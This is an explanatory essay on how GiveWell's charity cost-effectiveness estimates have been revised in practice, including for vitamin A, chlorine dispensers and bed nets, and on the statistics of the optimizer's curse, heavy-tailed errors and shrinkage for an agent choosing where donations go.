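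The estimate may change again. The new survey measured vitamin A deficiency in two ways, and the two measures "point in very different directions" for reasons GiveWell doesn't fully understand.

Acting on the new estimates also caused problems. Helen Keller left two states soon after it had started working there, because GiveWell's first state-level estimates put them below its cost-effectiveness threshold. The state governments were unhappy, and the states reported an immediate drop in coverage, though GiveWell hasn't verified this. An AI system that moves money every time an estimate changes could cause the same problems more often. GiveWell now plans to give more weight to factors outside the model when it decides whether to leave a place that is just below the threshold.

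The programme's multiple has since risen again. GiveWell puts its most recent vitamin A grant to Helen Keller at 25x, because it now directs the money to places where it expects the supplements to do the most good. That is almost the same as the initial estimate for Nigeria, but it depends on choosing the right places from noisy local data. GiveWell has said that the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high, may affect how it selects states.

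### Five million users who turned out to be two million

Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water programme puts chlorine tanks beside village water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi so that people can add a dose to their containers before filling them. GiveWell once rated the programme about as cost-effective as cash transfers, according to EA Forum's *Dispensers for Safe Water*. In January 2022, after new evidence that chlorination prevents more child deaths than people had thought, GiveWell recommended about $65 million for the programme, which it then estimated to be seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

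By the end of 2023, about 53,000 dispensers were in place, slightly more than planned, and spending was 8% under budget. Evidence Action's monitoring found that 56% of people were treating their water, against a forecast of 55%. All the data GiveWell had from its grantee suggested that the estimate was accurate.

The warning came from a separate study of water treatment and child survival in Kenya, which GiveWell had part-funded. Some of the study's villages happened to have dispensers. In March 2024 the study's researchers and Evidence Action shared an analysis showing much less chlorine use in those villages than Evidence Action had reported. The comparison was imperfect because the villages only partly overlapped, the methods differed, and much of the data came from the height of the COVID pandemic.

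Evidence Action therefore ran a fairer test in 69 Kenyan villages in late 2024. Its staff repeated their usual survey while independent surveyors tried to visit every household in the same villages. The results implied about 40% fewer users in Kenya than Evidence Action had believed. For Uganda and Malawi, which had no such test yet, GiveWell assumed a 25% cut. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the dispensers, published in September 2025, used these numbers to lower the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness from 7x to 5x.

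That cut was far too small. GiveWell had meanwhile paid for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi by the University of Chicago's Development Innovation Lab and the research group Innovations for Poverty Action. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* reports that the surveyors found about a third as many users as GiveWell had estimated, roughly 2 million instead of 5 million. Those totals give 40%, so one of the figures must be rounded. GiveWell gives no new multiple there, but if the benefit is proportional to the number of users, the original 7x falls to between 2x and 3x.

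Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* explains how its monitoring went so wrong. Evidence Action chose households to survey from lists provided by the village volunteers who looked after the dispensers and encouraged people to use them. The lists overrepresented known users and missed households that had never used chlorine or had stopped. Evidence Action's own field staff then tested the water by matching a sample's colour to a colour wheel, a judgment that their hopes could bias. Supervisors phoned 5 to 10% of the households afterwards and analysts looked for odd patterns in the data, but these checks could only confirm that staff had followed the procedure.

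GiveWell thinks that no single error was to blame, and that several moderate biases multiplied together.

The surveyors also found that about 30% of the dispensers they sampled had no chlorine. This only partly explained the low use, since some families didn't treat their water even when the dispenser was full.

GiveWell has stopped funding the programme in all three countries. Evidence Action, whose limit is $690 to save one year of healthy life, is closing the programme in Malawi, where it now estimates a cost of $1,061, and keeping the part of the Ugandan programme where it estimates $618. GiveWell maintains that the 2022 grant was right given the evidence it had, but says it should have paid for independent checks sooner. It has since spent $900,000 on outside surveys of Evidence Action's water programmes, equal to 1.4% of the original grant.

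### Nets and amoxicillin

Two other lookbacks barely changed the original estimates. In June 2023 GiveWell recommended $17.5 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), at about 15x. When staff reviewed a 2023 grant there, apparently this one, they looked for an effect on deaths, which they hadn't done in the other lookbacks.

The country's provinces hold their net campaigns in different years. GiveWell's researchers used a national household survey to compare children born just after a campaign reached their province with children born just before it. In GiveWell's June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, program director Alex Cohen said they had expected the campaigns to cut child mortality by about 25% and found a reduction very close to that. He added that the AI coding tool Claude Code had helped make the analysis feasible, with a lot of human checking.

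GiveWell has since published less impressive statistics. *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* gives a 16% fall in mortality, or 1.3 percentage points, among children born in the year after a campaign. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone can't rule out no effect. The evidence of a difference was stronger when the researchers tested all the groups born after a campaign together (p = 0.021). GiveWell's model predicts 28% fewer malaria deaths in the first year. If malaria causes up to half of child deaths in these areas, the model implies at most 14% fewer child deaths overall, which is close to the 16% but well below the 25%.

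The nets estimate has therefore passed a real but weak test, because the data would also have fitted an effect twice as large or a very small one. GiveWell says the survey and its other data led it to make a much larger grant than before. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes this $276 million grant, which GiveWell expects to avert 67,000 deaths.

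Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell directed about $13 million to Results for Development for its work advising Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. GiveWell's webinar recap, *Looking Back to Give Better*, reports that the share of health facilities stocking the right form of amoxicillin rose from about 48% to 90%. GiveWell wanted this change, but so did the government, which had asked for help and might have achieved it without the charity.

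To get some idea of what would have happened without the grant, GiveWell's researchers looked at medicines it didn't target, such as paracetamol and oral rehydration salts. Stocks of those also rose, but more slowly. A ministry official also told them that the charity had improved the way the government forecasts demand for the drug. GiveWell concludes, with low confidence, that the grant was about as cost-effective as it had predicted.

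The Tanzanian grant funded one of the five advisory programmes that GiveWell (2026) reviewed together. GiveWell rated all five at roughly 10x in retrospect and said it would probably make the grants again. But its staff spent only a week or two on each programme and updated only the costs and coverage figures. The coverage data was sometimes doubtful. In an Indian programme that gives iron tablets to schoolchildren, the charity's surveys showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points, while the government's data showed a rise of 17.

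### Older revisions

Some earlier revisions were larger, and a few started with errors that nobody needed fieldwork to find.

*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 reference work backed by the World Bank, estimated that deworming cost $3.41 per year of healthy life saved. Advocates of deworming cited the figure widely. In 2011 GiveWell examined the underlying spreadsheet and found five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to about $326, almost a hundred times as much. An agent that compared published estimates without seeing the calculations could not have noticed the errors, and would probably have put deworming at the top of its list.

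VillageReach was GiveWell's highest-rated charity from 2009 to 2011, when GiveWell thought it could save a life for under $1,000. The charity had improved the delivery of vaccines to clinics in one province of Mozambique, and vaccination rates there had risen sharply. When GiveWell reexamined the data in 2012, it gave more weight to a large rise in vaccination in a neighboring province where VillageReach didn't work. It was no longer clear how much of the increase in the first province VillageReach had caused.

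The Happier Lives Institute rates charities by how much they improve people's sense of wellbeing. In 2021 it estimated that StrongMinds, which treats depression in Africa with group therapy, was 12 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. Its estimate fell to about 9 in 2022 and 3.7 in 2023, then rose to about 5 in 2024, as the researchers added effects on patients' families and changed how they weighed the trials. GiveWell separately estimated about 2 in 2023. Changes in the charity's work accounted for hardly any of these differences.

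In 2024 GiveWell also revised its estimate for cash transfers, concluding that GiveDirectly's programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously thought. The estimate rose because GiveWell had begun to count gains to neighbours who received no money, and because it credited the transfers with larger increases in spending and with preventing some child deaths. The change affects how to read every multiple GiveWell publishes, since those multiples compare other programmes with cash transfers.

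GiveWell kept its old benchmark while it considered what to use in future, so the "x" still refers to roughly the older, lower value of cash. GiveDirectly's own programme now scores 3x to 4x on that scale. If GiveWell had raised the benchmark to match, every other programme's multiple would have dropped by the same factor. A programme at 18x, like the Uganda nets, is worth only about 4.5 to 6 times as much per dollar as GiveWell now thinks GiveDirectly's transfers are. An agent that tells a donor "nets are 18 times as good as giving people cash" therefore overstates the advantage of nets.

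### What GiveWell found when it attacked its own estimates

An evaluator can recheck a grant before it finishes. In 2023 GiveWell red-teamed its analysis of its four top charities, meaning that staff deliberately searched it for faults. They found 14 issues and classed 4 as mistakes and 10 as areas that needed more work. They guessed that fixing these would add between $5 million and $40 million of grants in 2024 and prevent a similar amount.

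GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, from December 2025, checks that guess. GiveWell thinks the exercise led to about $37 million in grants it wouldn't otherwise have made and prevented about $20 million that it would have made, which together is about a sixth of the roughly $340 million total. These figures are GiveWell's rough judgements about what it would have done without the exercise. It rates its progress on the 14 issues at between 4 and 8 out of 10.

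Most of the change came from one fault. For the number of people who die of each disease, GiveWell had mostly relied on a single source, IHME, which also supplied the rotavirus figures. When staff compared IHME's figures with others, they found large disagreements:

- IHME had greatly underestimated malaria in Chad. GiveWell directed more than $29 million in new funding there.
- GiveWell had overestimated the burden in Anambra, Nigeria, and decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign.
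- A new estimate of mortality in Cameroon led it to renew a $5 million grant to Helen Keller.
- For deaths of mothers in Nigeria, IHME's estimate and that of two UN agencies differ by a factor of about three. GiveWell plans to average its sources, and is looking for programmes that it may have undervalued.

Chad was probably unlucky twice, since the noisy insecticide-resistance data may already have steered money away from it.

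GiveWell had assumed that only 5 to 10% of people would have mosquito nets without distribution campaigns. After looking at surveys and talking to experts, it now thinks that 23 to 29% of young children in Nigeria, DRC, Chad and Zambia would use nets from other sources. This lowered its cost-effectiveness estimates for nets by 20 to 25% but didn't change any grants.

That makes sense for a funder that supports programmes above a set threshold. If a programme at 15x loses a quarter of its value, it is still at about 11x, and GiveWell would still fund it. But suppose an agent funds only the top-ranked programme, and it has nets at 15x and another programme at 13x. The same correction to nets would reverse the order and could move all of the money. One can therefore tell little about how much harm an error will do from its size without also knowing the rule that turns estimates into grants.

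### Stated error and observed error

We can use this record to roughly compare how uncertain GiveWell says it is with how far its estimates have moved. The Uganda model's errors had a spread of about 1.0 on the natural log scale, where a twofold revision in either direction is a change of 0.69. If the errors follow a bell curve with that spread, about half of all estimates should be wrong by a factor of two or more.

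The log ratios for the five lookbacks at the top of the table are 0.61 for vaccination incentives, −1.59 for vitamin A, −1.10 for dispensers (taking the result as a third) and about zero for the other two. Their typical size, as a root mean square, is

√((0.61² + 1.59² + 1.10² + 0² + 0²) / 5) ≈ 0.9

which is close to 1.0. Three of the five moved by a factor of nearly two or more, again about what the Uganda range would suggest. Adding the other four advisory programmes, and counting them all as unchanged, brings the typical size down to about 0.7.

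It is mildly reassuring that GiveWell seems honest about its uncertainty, but 0.9 measures the distance between an early estimate and a later one, not the distance from either to the truth. The two estimates also share many inputs. If GiveWell is wrong about how many deaths vaccines prevent in northern Nigeria, both the 4,300 and the 7,900 are wrong in the same proportion, and the error doesn't show up in the ratio between them. Of the five lookbacks, only the one on nets in DRC compared a prediction about deaths with data on deaths. The others mostly rechecked costs, coverage and what would have happened anyway.

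A weak recheck will also make an estimate look accurate. The estimates for the advisory programmes stayed close to their original figures partly because a two-week review of a few inputs couldn't have changed them much. The estimate for the dispensers looked accurate too while the only data came from Evidence Action.

GiveWell chose the grants for its first two lookbacks because enough time had passed, the grants were large or important, and the results could help with upcoming decisions. Those are good reasons to start with these grants, but they are not a random sample and may not resemble the rest.

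A stated range can leave out the input that turns out to be wrong, as happened with the dispensers. In September 2025 GiveWell gave a range of 4x to 6x based on its uncertainty about how much chlorination reduces child deaths, and 5x to 6x based on its uncertainty about how many children die in these areas. Each range covered the middle half of the possible values for one input and held the others fixed. Neither accounted for uncertainty about the number of users, and a few months later a change to that number lowered the estimate below both ranges.

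### Whether revisions lean downward

Because of the optimizer's curse, a funder that picks programmes with high estimates should expect those estimates to fall on average when it rechecks them. GiveWell's record doesn't clearly show such a fall.

In the lookbacks, cost-effectiveness estimates fell for vitamin A and dispensers but rose for vaccination incentives and Fortify Health, which helps Indian mills add iron and vitamins to flour. When GiveWell made its grant to Fortify Health in December 2021, it warned in *Fortify Health* of "a good chance" that the charity would reach only a limited scale. GiveWell now reports that the charity increased production 30-fold, spent well under its budget and was "far more cost-effective" than expected, but doesn't say by how much.

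For the five lookbacks with ratios, the average log ratio is about −0.4, so a typical estimate fell by about a third. But the standard error is also about 0.4, so five cases are too few to distinguish a real downward tendency from chance, and including Fortify Health would raise the average. The change in deaths averted depends on the largest grant. GiveWell expected its grants for vaccination incentives, vitamin A and dispensers to avert about 15,500 deaths together. If the dispensers avert a third of the 9,000 deaths expected from them, the total will be around 11,400, or about a quarter less.

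Estimates in the older cases fell more often when rechecked, with cash transfers as the exception. These are also the cases people remember, and a charity's fall from the top of a ranking attracts more attention than an estimate that holds up.

The inputs show a clearer pattern. GiveWell repeatedly underestimated how many people would get help without its money. Its figure rose from 5% to 45% for vitamin A, from 5–10% to 23–29% for nets, and from 67% to 76% for vaccination incentives. VillageReach's fall had a similar cause. GiveWell tended to overestimate costs in programmes that deliver goods directly. New Incentives, Fortify Health and the dispensers all cost less than planned, although some of the advisory programmes needed extra money. Favourable exchange rates may explain part of the savings. An agent with time to check only one input would do well to check the estimate of what would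 have happened without the money.

GiveWell can only look back on grants that it made, so the record leaves out programmes that missed its funding bar because it underestimated their cost-effectiveness. New Incentives might have been one of these. Cohen remembers it as "hovering around the bar" when GiveWell first considered it, and thinks that turning it down would have been a mistake.

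## Why the highest estimate tends to disappoint

A programme can do less good than estimated even if every study behind the estimate was sound. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low, and a funder who picks the highest will often pick one that is too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

### The proof

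Suppose a funder compares several programmes using unbiased estimates. "Unbiased" means that if the evaluator repeated the whole analysis many times with fresh data, the estimates for each programme would average out at its true value. The funder chooses the programme with the highest estimate, which may or may not be the best one. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, proves the result in one line:

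estimate(chosen) − true(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − true(best) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no programme has a higher true value than the best one, and the right-hand one because no programme has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last expression is the error in the estimate of one fixed programme, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the first expression, the funder's disappointment, averages zero or more.

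The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, equal in size or bell-shaped. Its middle expression also shows that the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the true value of the best programme on the list. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the curse from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as any single programme's average estimate. It also relates the curse to overfitting, where a machine-learning model matches its training data closely but does worse on new data.

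Unbiased estimates can still disappoint. Estimates are unbiased if they average to the true value, so programmes truly worth 10x get estimates that average 10x. But a funder knows the estimate and wants the true value. Programmes estimated at 20x need not be worth 20x on average, and they will probably be worth less if 20x is unusually high.

### The size of the disappointment

In the simplest case, all the programmes are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread. The lead of the programme with the highest estimate is then entirely error, and for a given spread, the average size of that lead depends only on the number of programmes.

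| Programmes compared | Winner's estimate is too high by (error spreads) | Typical winning estimate if every programme is truly worth 10x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10x |
| 2 | 0.56 | 14x |
| 3 | 0.85 | 17x |
| 5 | 1.16 | 20x |
| 10 | 1.54 | 25x |
| 100 | 2.51 | 45x |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 70x |

The last column assumes an error spread of 0.6 on the natural log scale, as in the earlier example with four multiplied inputs. With a spread of 1.0, roughly that of GiveWell's Uganda model, the highest of ten programme estimates would typically be about 47x.

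As an agent compares more programmes, the expected overestimate for the top one grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Going from one programme to ten adds 1.54 error spreads, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. Comparing ten programmes is therefore enough to make a 10x programme look like a 25x one.

The curse is weaker when some programmes really are better than others, because the best one more often has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler also simulated three programmes with evenly spaced true values, but got the disappointment wrong. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures after a reader found the mistake. If neighbouring programmes are one error spread apart, the funder picks the best programme 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.54 error spreads, rather than the 0.22 in the original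 paper. At a gap of two error spreads, the funder picks the best programme 92% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.21.

Ben-Haim's notes repeat the original figures twelve years after the correction. An agent that used those figures would underestimate the optimizer's curse by more than half when the gap equals one error spread.

### What a longer search buys

If programmes differ, searching through more of them finds better ones, but it also finds larger errors. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the second effect:

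average overstatement = σ × √(1 − λ) × m

Here σ is the error spread, m is the figure from the middle column of the table above, and λ is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between programmes. If λ is 0, the programmes are all equally good and the formula gives the simple case again.

Suppose true values average 10x with a standard deviation of 3x, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 3x. Then λ is 0.5, and on average half of the highest estimate's lead over the 10x average is real.

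| Programmes compared | Average winning estimate | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.6x | 11.8x |
| 10 | 16.5x | 13.3x |
| 100 | 20.6x | 15.3x |
| 1,000 | 23.8x | 16.9x |

An agent that compares 1,000 programmes instead of ten ends up with one that is 3.6 times as good. But the winning estimates overstate this gain by a factor of about two, so an agent that used them to decide whether to keep searching would search for too long.

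Better measurement can be as useful as a wider search. If the evaluator halved the error spread to 1.5x, the winner of ten programmes would have a lower average estimate (15.2x, down from 16.5x) but a higher average true value (14.1x, up from 13.3x). At the old level of error, the funder would have to compare about 24 programmes to reach the same average true value. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) proves that, in general, the options ranked highest are truly better on average when the estimates contain less noise. A donor who chose whichever evaluator published the highest figure could easily choose the worse one.

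### Whether the order is enough

A donor with one gift to make might reply that this doesn't matter, because they only need to know which programme is best, and an inflated estimate of the best programme still leads to the right choice.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winning option's estimated and true value from the loss caused by picking the wrong option. A funder who picks the best programme loses nothing by overrating it.

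Correcting for the curse doesn't always change the choice, either. Suppose every estimate has the same error spread and the funder has the same prior (belief about a programme's value before seeing its estimate) for every programme. The correction then moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the prior. In the example above that fraction is a half, so 16x becomes 13x, 14x becomes 12x, and the 16x programme still ranks first.

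But even when the order is right, a funder that uses a bar can make bad grants. In a pool of programmes whose true values average 5x, again with both spreads at 3x, some programmes will have estimates that clear a bar of 8x. Those programmes have an average estimate of 10.5x but an average true value of 7.7x, which is below the bar. GiveWell already discounts many of its inputs, which should reduce this problem for its own grants, but those discounts don't protect an agent that applies GiveWell's bar to its own rough estimates.

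### Poorly measured programmes rise to the top

The ranking itself goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbuzov gives an extreme example that also applies to charities. If ten programmes are equally good and the evaluator has measured only one of them perfectly, that programme gets the highest estimate only when the other nine estimates are all too low. This happens about once in 500 comparisons, whereas a random choice would pick that programme one time in ten.

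The best-measured programme can also rank below a programme that is truly worse. Suppose a funder looks at ten well-studied programmes and ten poorly studied ones. The true values in each group average 10x, with a standard deviation of 3x.

| Group | Error spread | Average of the highest estimate | Average true value of that programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten well-studied programmes | 1x | 14.9x | 14.4x |
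| Ten poorly studied programmes | 9x | 24.6x | 11.5x |

An agent that ranks all twenty programmes by their estimates will usually choose a poorly studied one. It expects about 25x and gets about 11.5x, when it could have got 14.4x from a programme much further down its list. The correction has to change the ranking here, because noisier estimates should move further toward the prior, as they do under shrinkage.

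The poorly studied programmes are also overrepresented at the bottom of the list. An agent that discards the lower half before looking more closely will lose some good programmes whose estimates came out low by chance.

Malaria nets have a long record of trials, while a new charity may have only a small pilot and optimistic projections. If both have the same published estimate, the new charity's true value is probably lower, unless the agent has other reasons to expect more from it. The same problem can arise within one programme, for example when GiveWell uses noisy state-level data to choose where to fund vitamin A supplements.

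### When a very high estimate is a warning

In that example, the agent could at least see which programmes were poorly studied. Often it sees only the estimate, and has to judge from that both how good the programme is and how reliable the estimate is.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu concluded in a 2012 paper on success and skill that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability, because an extreme result can be a sign that luck played a large part. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes their two models. In one, each success makes the next more likely, so early luck compounds. Extremely skilled people still do well, but they are rare, and lucky people of moderate skill outnumber them at the very top. As a result, the most successful group has lower average skill than the group just below it. The other model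 produces a similar result from random noise alone.

The same reasoning applies to estimates. Suppose the agent in the previous example can't tell the two groups apart and thinks any given estimate is equally likely to have an error spread of 1x or 9x. Bayes' rule gives the following.

| Published estimate | Chance that it is a precise one | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 12x | 72% | 11.3x |
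| 15x | 50% | 12.5x |
| 18x | 15% | 11.8x |
| 20x | 3% | 11.3x |
| 25x | Under 0.1% | 11.5x |

The expected true value rises with the estimate up to about 15x. Above that, it falls, because the estimate is so likely to be a noisy one. An agent should expect no more from the programme at 20x than from the one at 12x.

The size of this effect depends on how much the error spreads differ. If the noisy estimates had an error spread of 6x instead of 9x, the expected true value would peak at 12.6x and dip only to 12.3x before rising again. A high estimate therefore isn't always a bad sign, but an agent that finds one far above the rest should check the calculation behind it before moving any money.

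The blog post also describes how Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol tested the idea by comparing the earnings of 49,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. Average scores rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the top. This fits Denrell and Liu's models, but family connections could produce the same pattern, and the result may not apply to charities.

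### Errors that estimates share

The curse is weaker when the errors in different estimates tend to go in the same direction. Ben-Haim reprints an example from Smith and Winkler's original paper in which two options are equally good and each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount. For instance, both programmes could be worth 10x, with each estimated at either 13x or 7x.

- If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 13x in 75% of cases, so the winning estimate averages 11.5x.
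- If both estimates always have the same error, the winner is at 13x half the time and at 7x the other half, which averages 10x. There is no curse.
- If one estimate is always high when the other is low, the winner is always at 13x.

In most real cases, the errors are partly correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the highest of ten estimates for equally good programmes is too high by an average of 1.09 standard deviations of the error, compared with 1.54 when the errors are independent.

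GiveWell's estimates share inputs such as moral weights, the cash benchmark and some of the data on deaths, so the optimizer's curse among its programmes is probably smaller than it would be if all their uncertainty were independent. An agent that collects estimates from many evaluators loses this advantage because each evaluator makes its own errors.

Choosing among programmes neither causes nor corrects an error that all their estimates share. If GiveWell valued a child's life too highly, its estimates for all life-saving programmes would be too high. An error shared by only some of the estimates is harder to notice. If one data source overstates malaria deaths in a region, every malaria programme there moves up the list, and an agent may take their agreement as evidence that the estimates are right.

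### Rare errors of enormous size

The calculations so far assume that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare, but real errors can be larger than that assumption suggests. The old deworming figure of $3.41 per healthy year was too low by a factor of almost 100, or about 4.6 on the natural log scale. If errors followed a bell curve with a spread of 1.0 on that scale, fewer than three estimates in a million would be too favourable by that much or more, but this one appeared in a table of nine revisions. The table isn't a fair sample, but the case suggests that very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows.

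A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, being more selective can lead to a worse choice. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows this with a model in which half the agents have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0. Each agent's performance is skill plus noise, and an observer looks only at agents whose performance is above some cutoff.

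When the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 76% of the agents above a cutoff of 1 have the higher skill, and 94% of those above a cutoff of 3 do. When the noise is heavy-tailed (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the share falls from 67% at a cutoff of 1 to 59% at 3 and 53% at 10, so extremely strict selection does little better than picking at random, which would give 50%.

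Denrell and colleagues prove that the share returns to 50% if and only if the noise is "long-tailed", meaning that when it exceeds some very large number, it almost certainly exceeds that number plus 1 as well. An extra point of skill then hardly affects who gets over a very high cutoff.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general results about AI training that rewards a system according to an imperfect measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In terms of charities, each estimate is the true value plus an error that is independent of it, and true values have a finite average. An agent considers only the programmes whose estimates exceed a cutoff, and keeps raising that cutoff.

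- With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value above the cutoff falls back to the average of all programmes. This requires that a very large sum of two errors nearly always comes from one huge error, not from two moderate ones. It also requires extreme true values to be sufficiently rarer than equally extreme errors.
- With light-tailed errors, the average true value above the cutoff rises without limit. This requires that the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible next to the chance of an error above t, as it does on a bell curve, and that true values have no upper limit.

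In the heavy-tailed case, the agent chooses a charity with a very high estimate, but almost all of that estimate is error. The agent therefore does no better than it would by picking a charity at random.

How well estimates track true values among the top options depends on whether the true values or the errors have the heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers true values and independent errors that both follow power laws, a type of heavy-tailed distribution. If true values have the heavier tail, the correlation between estimates and true values among the top options approaches 1. This is some reassurance for people who believe that a few programmes are vastly better than the rest. If errors have a much heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, but in one of the paper's numerical examples this happens only in about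 the top one in four million options. The theorems describe the limit, and a real list of charities may be nowhere near it.

All of these results assume that errors don't depend on true values. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which only mediocre options have noisy estimates. True values follow a bell curve, and errors have a spread of 2 for options within one standard deviation of the average and are zero for the rest. Nearly every extremely high estimate then belongs to a mediocre option, even though no error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value above the cutoff returns to the overall average. By direct calculation, it instead approaches the top of the mediocre band, which is still a poor result for such strict selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a worse case, in which the least valuable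 options have the largest errors and strict selection drives the average true value to its minimum.

The theorems assume that errors are added to true values, but errors in a charity's cost-effectiveness model mostly multiply, so it makes more sense to apply the theorems to the logarithms of the estimates. Ordinary uncertainty about inputs produces roughly a bell curve of errors on that scale, and with such errors a higher estimate still suggests a better charity. The danger comes from blunders, such as misplacing a decimal point or mixing up two evaluators' units, which can multiply a figure by 100 or more.

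Suppose one estimate in a hundred is a hundred times too high because of a blunder, and blunders are equally likely for good and bad programmes. A list of ten programmes has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a list of 1,000 will contain about ten. If most programmes are truly worth around 5x, the estimates for those ten will be around 500x and will probably take the top places. An agent that picks the highest estimate is then choosing almost at random among the 1,000 programmes. It could avoid this by checking the calculations behind the few highest estimates.

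### Publication bias and optimism

Publication bias and optimism also make programmes look better than they are. Publication bias distorts the evidence before any funder compares programmes, and optimism leads analysts to round their guesses up. Either would mislead an evaluator who looked at only one programme. The optimizer's curse arises only when a funder chooses between programmes, and it occurs even when the evidence is unbiased and the analysts are not optimistic.

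Publication bias comes from a similar process, since journals also select the more striking results. A published estimate may therefore have been selected twice, once by a journal and once by a funder, and correcting for one selection leaves the other. Suppose ten programmes are each truly worth 10x, publication bias inflates every estimate by half, and the error spread is 0.6 on the log scale. The highest estimate will typically be about 38x. Removing the publication bias lowers it to 25x, which is still two and a half times the true value.

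Rechecking the programmes that the funder turned down can help tell these problems apart. Under publication bias or optimism, their estimates will tend to be too high as well. Under the curse alone, they will tend to be slightly too low, because the errors average zero over the whole list and the winner's error tends to be positive. Among ten equally good programmes, the winner's estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations of the error too high, and the other nine are on average 0.17 too low.

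GiveWell's lookbacks can't provide this test, because they leave out the programmes it turned down.

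## How to discount an estimate

Discounting an estimate means moving it toward what programmes of that kind usually achieve. The noisier the estimate, the further it should move. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the simplest version assumes that the true values of programmes and the errors in their estimates both follow bell curves:

discounted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

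w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior mean is what an agent expects from the programme before seeing its estimate. The prior variance is the square of the spread of true values around that mean, and the error variance is the square of the error spread. The weight w is the share of the gap between the estimate and the prior mean that the agent keeps. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

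Suppose an agent has to choose one of three programmes, and believes that programmes of this kind average 8x with a spread of 4x.

| Programme | Estimate | Error spread | Weight w | Discounted value | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24x | 12x | 0.1 | 9.6x | 3.8x |
| B | 16x | 4x | 0.5 | 12x | 2.8x |
| C | 12x | 2x | 0.8 | 11.2x | 1.8x |

For A, the prior variance is 16 and the error variance is 144, so w is 16/(16 + 144), or 0.1. A's estimate is 16x above the prior mean, and the agent keeps a tenth of that difference. A then drops from first place to last, and B ranks first.

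If the prior is right, shrinkage also removes the optimizer's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) explains that the discounted value already uses all the information in the estimates, including which programme came top, so learning the winner doesn't change it. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, makes the same point about product teams. Raw test results can overstate a team's impact and distort how a company divides its resources, but Bayesian estimates avoid this when the prior is correct.

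### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for shrinkage in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He aimed the post at donors who multiplied several rough guesses together, treated the product as a charity's expected value, and gave to the charity with the highest one.

In Karnofsky's simplest example, one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site, accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, three 5-star reviews give a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. This is the shrinkage formula with w = n/(n + 10), where n is the number of real reviews. Charities don't have review counts, so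 Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to work out the version that uses error spreads.

Karnofsky also objected to multiplying a distrusted estimate by a round figure such as 10%, because the figure has no connection to how noisy the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior. The extreme case is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises to do an enormous amount of good, or to refrain from enormous harm, in return for a few dollars. A donor who assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still values it at 0.0001 times its size, so a large enough claim always justifies paying. If instead the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the error spread is as large as the claim, X, the discounted value is X/(X² + 1). That value falls as the claim grows, from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

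That result depends on the error spread growing with the claim. If a misplaced decimal point raised C's published estimate to 120x and the agent kept the error spread at 2x, the formula would return about 98x. Shrinkage corrects for ordinary noise, but an agent still has to check separately for mistakes like this one.

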